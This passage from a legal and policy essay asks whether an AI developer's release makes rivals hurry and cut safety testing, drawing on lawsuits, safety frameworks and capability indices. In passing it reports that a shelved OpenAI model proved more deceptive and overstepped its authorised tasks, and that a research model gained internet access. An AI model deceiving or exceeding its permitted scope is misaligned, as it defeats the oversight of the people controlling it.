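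The evidence is weaker than the detailed story suggests. The Raines attribute the one-week figure to "reports", and much of the account appeared in the Washington Post in July 2024. In that article, an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, and a member of the team that tested for catastrophic risks said that a week had been enough to complete the tests. The Raines quote the admission that the process was "squeezed" but leave out both of these statements. Other families have since made the same allegation, for example in the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), but this adds little evidence if they all rely on the same press reports.

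It is also unclear whether longer testing would have caught the fault. The Raines point out that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a self-harm safety test when OpenAI asked it one question at a time. When OpenAI later tested it in multi-turn conversations, which is how Adam used it, the score fell to 73.5 percent. The Raines treat this as proof of bad testing, but if the months of testing that OpenAI had planned would also have used single questions, the hurry made no difference. They also blame OpenAI for loosening ChatGPT's instructions about suicide, first in May 2024 and again in February 2025. The second change would be hard to attribute to Google's event, which took place nine months earlier.

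The defendants in the complaint include up to ten unnamed investors who, the Raines allege, pressed OpenAI to speed up deployment for financial or competitive reasons. If the investors mainly wanted revenue, OpenAI might have hurried whatever Google did, which is another reason it is difficult to blame Google.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The company said in a November 2025 filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

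The allegation about testing remains unproven, and the case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The proceeding began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By 1 December it had 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would take it outside product liability law.

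The Raines did not sue Google, so their case won't settle whether a developer that releases first is liable for a rival's haste. They use the competition with Google to argue that OpenAI was reckless. Even so, the San Francisco cases may be the best chance for OpenAI's launch and testing records to become public.

### Shorter tests in 2025 and a second "code red"

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, a comparison from the report that City AM repeated in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The report drew on eight sources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), so it is good evidence that testing got shorter.

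The coverage is much better evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests than of why it did. It describes OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, but doesn't connect the shorter tests to any of their releases. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. If that explains most of the change, OpenAI was working faster but not necessarily less carefully. One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", but a court would need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped and which it had only sped up.

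OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 is a better example of a company moving a date. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" of his own, telling staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2, its next model, forward from later in December, and it came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the model but wasn't the reason it was coming out that week.

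Even if The Verge was right and Simo was wrong, Gemini 3 moved GPT-5.2's release forward by a few weeks at most. The code red also slowed OpenAI's other projects, so the company as a whole may not have sped up.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic openly cited its competitors when it loosened a safety commitment in 2026. In 2023 it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, a paper by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London). On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that promise with a more flexible approach.

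Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments had not seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

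This is strong evidence that competition in general affects what companies promise. Anthropic cited competition in its own policy, and a senior executive repeated the reason on the record. However, none of these statements mentions a particular release. A plaintiff who wanted to hold OpenAI or Google responsible for the change could not say which of their models had caused it, and Anthropic's competitors are reacting to its models too. Companies that loosen their rules also have an obvious motive to blame competitors, because that sounds better than saying the rules had become bad for business.

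Dropping a promise to pause increases risk only if Anthropic later reaches a point at which it would have paused under the old policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with another commentator that Anthropic "stopped pretending to have red lines" at which it would pause alone. If Anthropic was never going to pause, competitors made it admit this but didn't change its conduct.

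The new policy isn't weaker in every respect, so it would be an overstatement to call the whole revision corner-cutting. Anthropic (2026) said that it had added measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the policy provides for published risk reports and outside review.

### Safety policies that allow for a careless competitor

Some companies have written down in advance that they may weaken their safeguards because of what a competitor does. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their risks with those of competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

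The reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to the risk that already exists. Suppose company A's model will help anyone design a pathogen. If company B's equally capable model refuses to, a terrorist can use A's instead. On this view, B's safeguards achieve little, so B might as well relax them.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the most detailed clause of this kind. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim to be so. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that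 the same update removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the risks OpenAI treats as critical.

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The policy's reasoning was that lowering them would then add only a small amount of risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it followed its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still allowed for weaker security if comparable public models were less secure. Three other companies' policies are vaguer. Microsoft, for example, considers how much its model adds to what people can do with existing tools, including other companies' models.

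A clause like this helps a plaintiff because it puts B's predicted reaction in writing before A releases anything. But OpenAI's clause only permits the company to relax safeguards, so a plaintiff still has to prove that OpenAI used the clause. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards without announcing it, it broke its own rules, and the plaintiff would need internal records to prove that it had relaxed them.

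The clause also covers fewer cases than the acceleration claim. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if A's model is both dangerous and poorly protected. If A releases a highly capable model with excellent safeguards, the clause doesn't allow OpenAI to relax its own, even if it is losing many customers. Such clauses therefore support a claim against a first developer that was careless, but provide very little support for a claim against one that was only fast.

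A's lawyers would add that OpenAI's own framework allows it to relax its safeguards only if the overall risk stays about the same. If OpenAI judged that correctly, there is little added risk to hold anyone responsible for. But Williams and colleagues give good reasons to expect mistakes. B has to work out how capable A's model is and how well A has protected it, even though A may keep some protections secret. Competitive pressure could also bias B towards concluding that A is careless.

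Even if B knew everything about A's model, it could easily misjudge the total risk. If both models give dangerous health advice, more people receive it than if only A's does. A criminal may not know that A's model is less protected, or may already be using B's. If each model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, having both roughly doubles the chance that one escapes. Williams and colleagues also warn that removing safeguards may weaken B's legal position, because a company that recognised a risk and installed safeguards against it would struggle to argue later that the risk was unforeseeable.

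These texts change often, and a court needs the version in force when B made its decision. Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy with version 3.0, which has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", as does version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July. According to TIME's report on version 3.0, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise to delay would then depend on A's speed as well as A's carelessness, because it would no longer bind Anthropic if a competitor took the lead, however safe the competitor's model was. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its rules too.

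### When OpenAI held back

There is also good evidence that companies sometimes slow down despite competition. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

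OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

A defendant's expert should emphasize the shelved model. OpenAI had finished the product and chosen a launch month, but gave up the release because of its own test results. A company that always matched its competitors' pace regardless of risk would not have done this. The decision also suggests that B can resist pressure when it wants to, which makes a decision to hurry look more like B's own choice.

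The plaintiff's expert could reasonably reply that the delays were short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers may have waited only a month or so longer for a new model, and the autumn pause lasted 11 days. A company can delay briefly after alarming results and still face steady pressure to test less the rest of the time. No one knows how long OpenAI would have waited without competitors. Still, the episode should make a court reluctant to presume that a rival always hurries.

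Competition can also favour caution because, as Williams and colleagues note, a reputation for safety may help a company attract customers, partners and staff. The public record probably understates such caution, since employees have more reason to tell a journalist about a rushed launch than about one that was on schedule and fully tested.

| Episode | Did a date move? | Did testing shrink? | Was a rival's release the reason? | Best public evidence |
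|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2022–23 | Probably, but no earlier date is known | Reportedly, through faster reviews | Very probably (ChatGPT) | Press reports from inside Google |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2024 | Alleged | Alleged, from months to a week | Alleged (Google's planned event) | Complaint drawing on press reports |
| OpenAI's testing, 2025 | Not shown | Yes, but perhaps partly through efficiency | No particular release | Eight unnamed sources |
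| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 2025 | Reportedly, by weeks at most | Not shown | Reportedly (Gemini 3), but OpenAI disputes it | Press reports and a public denial |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | No | No, but a safety promise went | Competition in general | Company policy and a named executive |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes, the release was called off | No, poor test results stopped the release | No | A named executive |

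The evidence of a company's motive is best in episodes where the company was not responding to a particular release. When a particular release was involved, the evidence comes from unnamed sources or disputed allegations, so a plaintiff would need B's internal records.

### The records a litigant would seek

Much of this public evidence might not be admissible against Firm A. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A company's own statements can be used against it, but that rule doesn't make Firm B's statements admissible against Firm A. So Kaplan's explanation to TIME would probably be admissible against Anthropic, but probably not against a competitor accused of making Anthropic hurry, unless Kaplan repeated it as a witness. Courts make exceptions for statements of a person's motive or plan at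 the time and for routine business records. An email that says "we have to launch before Google, so drop the second round of tests" therefore has a much better chance of being admitted than an interview about the same decision.

The most useful records are all the dated versions of B's launch calendar, especially the last one from before B learned of A's release and the first one from afterwards. B may have learned of the release weeks in advance, as OpenAI allegedly did with Google's event, so the plaintiff's request for records should go back well before A's announcement. If B had already moved its launch date before it heard about A's release, the claim is seriously weakened.

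Testing plans should come next, along with the results of the tests B ran. The plaintiff needs a list of the tests B dropped or shortened, any cancelled bookings with outside evaluators, and the fault each test might have found, because a total number of weeks isn't enough to show corner-cutting. Staff requests for more time are especially valuable if someone replied with a reason.

Board papers and safety committee minutes may show other pressures on B to release, such as an investor who wanted revenue before a funding round or a large customer with a deadline. The same request should cover B's messages with investors, given what the Raines allege about OpenAI's. If B's safety framework has a clause about competitors, the plaintiff should also ask for any assessment of A's model made under it. OpenAI, for example, could hardly "rigorously confirm" that a competitor's safeguards were weak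 without creating records on the subject.

The plaintiff should also ask for the same records from a launch when no competitor was about to release anything. If B routinely drops a third of its planned tests, A's release may have changed nothing.

Former executives can be another source of evidence. According to the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, spent a year documenting what he considered Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". Such notes may help date a decision, but Sutskever had fallen out with the company's management, and the notes may contain little about testing. The plaintiff would want from A any forecast of how competitors would react, like those OpenAI commissioned before releasing GPT-4.

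If the plaintiff sues only A, B is not a party, and the plaintiff will have to subpoena its records. B will probably object that its testing plans are trade secrets and that its lawyers' risk reviews are privileged. A judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the documents, but privilege may keep some of the frankest discussions out of the case. The plaintiff should also ask B to preserve its records as early as possible, because companies often set internal chat messages to delete automatically, and the messages from the week B changed its plans may be the only ones that show why.

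## Measuring how far one release moved the industry

If Firm B's records show that it hurried because of Firm A's release, a court still has to decide by how much, and then do the same for Firms C and D. It is looking for a difference between two courses of events:

$$\text{acceleration effect} = Y_1 - Y_0.$$

Here $Y_1$ is a rival's progress or care after A's release, and $Y_0$ is what it would have been without the release. If rival B reached some level of capability in May and would otherwise have reached it in July, the release sped up its progress by two months. If B ran 20 safety tests and would otherwise have run 45, its care fell by 25 tests. A's own progress doesn't count, because the measure covers only the release's effect on rivals.

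Nobody can observe $Y_0$, so every method can only guess at it. The effect on one rival can also differ from the effect on the industry. If C was always going to build the first dangerous system in April, moving B's system from July to May doesn't change when the first one arrives.

### Comparing release dates

The simplest method is to compare the time between B's model releases before and after A's release. This assumes that B's pace would otherwise have stayed the same, but AI companies rarely keep a steady pace.

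Release dates collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show how a before-and-after comparison can greatly overstate the effect of one release. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 on 13 November, 98 days later. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 28 days after GPT-5.1. The comparison would therefore attribute a 70-day reduction in OpenAI's release interval to Gemini 3. But according to press reports, OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward by a few weeks at most, and its next four intervals were 56, 28, 49 and 77 days. OpenAI was probably switching to smaller and more frequent releases anyway.

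Economists usually deal with this problem by adding a comparison group that the event didn't affect. Such a group is hard to find here because every leading developer sees A's release. An expert could compare B's chatbot with B's other products, but if B moves staff from those products to hurry the chatbot, the other products slow down and the comparison exaggerates the effect.

### What the instruments of late 2026 measure

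Release dates don't measure how good the models are. An expert can measure progress itself with pretraining loss, a capability index or an outside assessment of how fast a company's research is going.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Developers often convert the loss into perplexity. A loss of 0.904, using natural logarithms, is a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) is about as uncertain as a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

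Companies rarely publish these figures. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's less than two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

A series like this is appealing evidence because the company measures every model on the same text, but it works only for comparing models within one company. Each developer measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026) also points out, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. A lower loss for developer A than for developer B therefore doesn't show that A is ahead.

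The bigger problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan illustrated this by setting loss beside AECI, Anthropic's version of a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
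| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It scores 15 points higher on AECI than GPT-4o, which has the same loss. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic built AECI and has some interest in the results, but Epoch AI's independent index ranks the four models in the same order, with gaps of similar size.

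If A releases a reasoning model and B responds by putting all its effort into reinforcement learning, B's loss could stay flat while its models get far better. An expert who relied on loss would find no acceleration. According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that a company can shift the loss figure through its choice of training set-up or test format, and that a limit based on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. B's ability to shift the figure matters in a lawsuit because B may have its own reasons to look fast or slow.

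A capability index avoids some of this by testing finished models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 a month. An expert can convert points into months by dividing by 1.2.

The scores are less exact than they look. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, a range equal to about five months of progress. Epoch AI also revises the scores as it adds data and changes its method. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* explains the most recent change, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 153.99 in Epoch AI's earlier analysis to 153.06 in the later one. That difference equals more than three weeks of progress,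 about as much as the whole effect reported for some rushed launches, so both sides' experts should use the same version of the scores.

Better models also make a release's effect on the industry harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

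The third method is outside inspection. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the closest thing yet to an expert report on how fast one developer is progressing.

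Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On AECI, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the past year may have brought anywhere from 13 to 35 months of progress at the old rate. When models from all developers were included, the ratio was 1.4.

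METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means AI added 0.8 of the old rate and everything else added 0.2. Over a year, that 0.2 comes to about two and a half months of progress at the old rate, split among new staff, extra chips and pressure from rivals. A plaintiff who wants to blame a competitor for Anthropic's speed would therefore have little to point to, unless competition also contributed to the 80 percent. It would have if Anthropic handed so much research to AI because it feared falling behind.

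None of these instruments measures care. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a few that come closer: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If B published the last two every month, a drop in oversight after A's release would be worth investigating. For now, evidence about care must come mostly from lists of tests.

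### Testing for a break in a trend

An expert can fit a line to capability scores from before A's release and check whether later models score above it. This assumes that the trend would have continued without the release and that nothing else changed it at the same time.

Analysts can find breaks in a trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the losses of OpenAI's models and put the break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

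But whether a break appears depends on the measure. Epoch AI's index shows no comparable bend in February 2026: the best score rose in a roughly straight line from September 2024 until at least June 2026, and OpenAI made most of the models that set the records. The two measures also give different results for 2024. Epoch AI found a 90 percent acceleration on its index in April of that year. Growth in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time, sped up by only 40 percent, and not until October. If a release in September 2024 was the true cause, the April break came five months too early.

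OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini that September. DeepSeek followed with a reasoning model in January 2025, and Anthropic did in February. If any single release sped up the whole industry, OpenAI's is a good candidate. However, the index can't show whether rivals copied OpenAI or were already working on the same idea.

A faster rise in the index may not even show that rivals sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist split the index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this account, the best score in the industry rose faster in 2024 because the company setting most of the records had sped up. A court that used the industry trend to measure rivals' progress would have mistaken OpenAI's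 own acceleration for an effect on its rivals.

The late acceleration at Anthropic is consistent with two explanations. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI doing research. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic may well have been following OpenAI's lead, but too late for any test for a break around the release date to detect it.

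### Why one month is so hard to detect

Even without any of these complications, there are too few models. Take an invented index that rises by 1.2 points a month, with individual models scattered around the trend by 3 points (one standard deviation). Firm A releases a model, and its rivals then release six. If A's release moved the rivals forward by a month, their models should lie 1.2 points above the old line on average. The standard error of that average is

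$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.2.$$

The standard error is as large as the effect. If the six models turn out to be 1.2 points above the line, the 95 percent interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.6 points, which means the release could have done anything from slowing the rivals down by one month to speeding them up by three.

By the usual statistical standard, an effect has to be about twice its standard error before an expert can tell it from zero. For a one-month shift, that requires

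$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 3}{1.2}\right)^2 = 25$$

models. Even then the test would miss a true one-month effect about half the time, because chance would often put the average a little too low. To catch it four times in five, the expert would need about 49.

Civil cases don't require 95 percent confidence, only that a fact is more likely than not. An estimate one standard error above zero gives roughly an 84 percent chance that the release had some accelerating effect, if we start with no view either way and ignore every other cause. But the same estimate is almost useless for deciding how many months of acceleration to hold the developer responsible for.

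Real models scatter less than the invented ones. The 13 models that set a record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026 have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around the trend line. If the trend were known exactly, six of them would be enough to detect a one-month shift, but the expert has to estimate the trend from the same models. With seven evenly spaced models before a release and six after it, the standard error of a jump in the line is about 1.3 points, slightly more than a month of progress. Detecting a one-month shift would take nearly 60 record-setting models, or about eight years at the recent pace.

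OpenAI made ten of the 13 models, so if it were the first developer, only three would be from rivals. Including weaker models gives a bigger sample, but they scatter more, and many aren't independent. For example, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day, so one decision produced three rows in the table.

A trend test could detect a shift of about six months, so an expert who finds no break in the trend can reasonably rule out an effect of that size. The test can't settle a dispute over whether a release sped the industry up by four weeks.

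### Other causes of the same pattern

More data wouldn't isolate the effect of A's release if something else changed at the same time. For example, a good new chip usually reaches several developers within months of each other. If A's model and its rivals' next models all benefited from that chip, they would improve together even if no developer reacted to another. Hardware may explain less of recent progress than outsiders assumed, since most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. But better training methods also spread between companies, through papers and people changing jobs.

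The natural remedy, adjusting for how much computing power each rival had, can remove part of the effect being measured. Suppose A's release excites investors, who give B the money for another data centre. B's new chips are part of the acceleration A caused, so adjusting for them would hide it.

Rivals also react before a release, as OpenAI allegedly did when it learned of Google's plans in 2024. The comparison should therefore start from the day B learned of A's plans, not the day of A's release.

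Companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, which affects both how a competitor appears to respond to a release and the trend that response is compared with. B may have finished a model in the autumn and released it after A's launch in the spring. In that case, A's release changed what the public could see but not what B could build. Kaplan's published charts include three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 noted that the last is well ahead of anything the company has released. Such models can also change the measured trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares METR's estimate with an earlier one and reports that including more of Anthropic's internal models raised the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz thinks public models alone could support the claim that progress jumped once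 and otherwise kept the same pace.

Finally, an acceleration can be temporary. B might release one model two months early but the next on its original date, or train one unusually expensive model to match A and then return to its normal budget. In both cases, a measurement taken just after A's release would show a gain that is gone a year later. If the concern is corner-cutting, that brief period may be all that matters, because the badly tested product was on sale. If the concern is a shortened timeline, the court needs to know whether the gain lasted until dangerous capabilities arrived.

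### Asking forecasters about alternative plans

A different approach is to ask people, before the release, how they expect rivals to respond to each of several release plans. OpenAI tried this before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023.

In the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI said it was worried about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", the spread of bad norms and accelerated AI timelines. It called these concerns "acceleration risk" and gave them as one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

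OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the timing of the launch, the publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The forecasters predicted that several things would reduce acceleration, including:

- delaying GPT-4 by a further six months
- publicising it more quietly than OpenAI had publicised GPT-3

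OpenAI added that recent launches had shown the limits of low-key publicity, particularly when a model has new abilities that ordinary people can easily use. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT, released less than four months earlier, would fit that description.

A separate evaluation of international stability found that GPT-4 would most probably affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed factors that can intensify acceleration, such as government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, scientists passing on know-how and existing export-control agreements.

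OpenAI didn't publish the indicators, the number of forecasters, or how much acceleration the forecasters thought a six-month delay would prevent. It described the approach as "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates. The exercise supports the claim that the timing of a release affects rivals, because forecasters with good track records judged that it does, but it gives a court no figure to use.

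OpenAI doesn't appear to have repeated the exercise in a later system card. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, for example, opens by comparing the new model with existing ones and reports finding no significant increase in safety risk (OpenAI, 2025). That comparison concerns what the new model can do, not how competitors will react to it. OpenAI may have continued to commission forecasts privately.

Forecasts are useful because they address $Y_0$ directly. Suppose forecasters give B a 60 percent chance of launching by June if A releases in March, and a 35 percent chance if A waits until September. The difference of 25 percentage points estimates the effect of A's choice. Factors that would be the same under both plans, such as chips or investors, don't contribute to the difference.

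Nobody can check half of a forecaster's answer, because it concerns a release date that didn't happen. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so no one will know what would have happened if it had launched in September instead. A forecaster's record comes from questions with known answers, and even an excellent record doesn't show that the forecaster can estimate how much a delay would change. Forecasters also rarely have the inside knowledge they need, such as how close B's model is to being ready.

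Forecasts would be much more useful in court if companies asked about things an outsider can verify later, such as B's launch date or the number of days B gives outside testers, and had forecasters record probabilities under each plan before the company chose one. Scoring the forecasts for the chosen plan would then at least show whether the forecasters understood B. A forecast commissioned after the lawsuit starts is much less useful because everyone already knows what B did.

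### Rebuilding the rival's schedule

The remaining method uses B's own records. Courts are familiar with a similar method from construction disputes, where experts compare the planned schedule with what the builders did to work out who caused which delay. Here the expert makes the same comparison to work out how much time the release saved B.

Suppose the last schedule B made before learning of A's plans set a release date of 1 September, but B released on 1 May. A's plans appear to have sped up B's release by four months, but schedules often slip. If B's previous launches came a month late on average, B would probably have released around 1 October, and the effect is five months. If those launches ranged from two weeks early to ten weeks late, an honest expert would give a range of about three and a half to six months.

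Next the expert has to subtract the effect of other causes. If an investor had also insisted on a July launch, and B would have obeyed, then A's release moved B's launch forward by only two months, from July to May. The expert must also find out which task was holding up B's launch. If B was waiting for servers rather than test results, dropping tests made the model less safe without making the launch earlier.

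This method assumes that B's plans were sincere and that the expert can see all of them. Plans may be too optimistic, and managers sometimes set an early date to make staff hurry. Interviews can help, but it would be a mistake to rely on B's engineers' estimates of how much faster they worked after A's release. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey about the use of AI models for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

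Internal documents can also differ from the public version. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement wasn't exactly false, but an expert who had only that would have missed most of the useful information.

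The published assessment also omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The worry is reasonable, but it means that some of the best evidence about acceleration will stay out of public view. Experts could still see it under a court order that protects trade secrets.

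Internal records are clearly the best evidence that a single rival cut corners, but they are less helpful for showing that a release shortened timelines. The plaintiff would need the schedules of every company that might have reached the dangerous capability first, including any in China that an American court can't compel to produce documents. An expert would then have to work out which company would have got there first if A had waited. With good records from B and C but none from anyone else, the expert could responsibly offer only a range for how much A's release shortened the timeline, and that range might well include zero.

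## Whether the rival's own decision ends the first developer's liability

Suppose the hospital patient can prove that Firm A's release made Firm B drop the test that would have caught the dosing fault. A's lawyers will reply that B's managers chose to drop the test, knowing what it was for and free to keep it. They will argue that this decision was a superseding cause, an intervening act that ends A's liability. This is probably A's best defence, because it can succeed even if B's records show beyond doubt why B hurried.

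### The tests in the Restatements

American courts often start from the Restatements of Torts, which set out the case law as a series of rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes them. A Restatement doesn't bind a court until the court adopts it, and states follow different editions.

The Restatement (Second), whose sections on negligence came out in 1965, covers intervening acts in sections 442 to 449. Section 442 lists six things for a court to consider:

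- whether the intervening act caused a different kind of harm from the one the first actor's negligence threatened
- whether the act or its results look extraordinary in hindsight
- whether it happened independently of the situation the first actor created
- whether a third person was responsible for it
- whether that person wronged the victim and is liable for it
- how blameworthy that person was

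The last three help A, because B made a deliberate choice about its own product and the patient can sue B for it. The patient would rely on the others, especially the fact that B was reacting to A's release.

The sections that follow give more definite rules. Sections 444 to 446 deal with things like a frightened person's reaction to danger and have little bearing on a business decision. The rest matter more:

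| Section | Rule | Effect on Firms A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 442A | An intervening act doesn't end liability if the first actor's negligence foreseeably raised the risk of harm through it and was a substantial factor in the harm | Helps the patient if A should have expected B to hurry |
| 442B | If the harm is of the kind that made the conduct negligent, it doesn't matter how it came about, unless a third person caused it on purpose and outside the risk created | Helps only if the danger from other companies' products is what made the release negligent |
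| 443 | A normal consequence of the situation the negligence created is not a superseding cause | Leaves the experts to argue about whether hurrying is normal |
| 447 | Another person's negligence doesn't end liability if the first actor should have expected it, if a reasonable person wouldn't find it highly extraordinary, or if it was a normal consequence and not extraordinarily negligent | Helps more if B shortened its tests than if B abandoned them |
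| 448 | Another person's intentional tort or crime does end liability, unless the first actor should have realised that someone might take the opportunity | Matters if B knew of the fault and hid it |
| 449 | If the likelihood of the act is what made the first actor negligent, the act doesn't end liability, even if it was a crime | Defeats A's defence if B's likely haste is what made the release negligent |

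All of these rules assume that the first actor was negligent. If releasing the model was reasonable, the first developer wins without having to mention the rival's decision.

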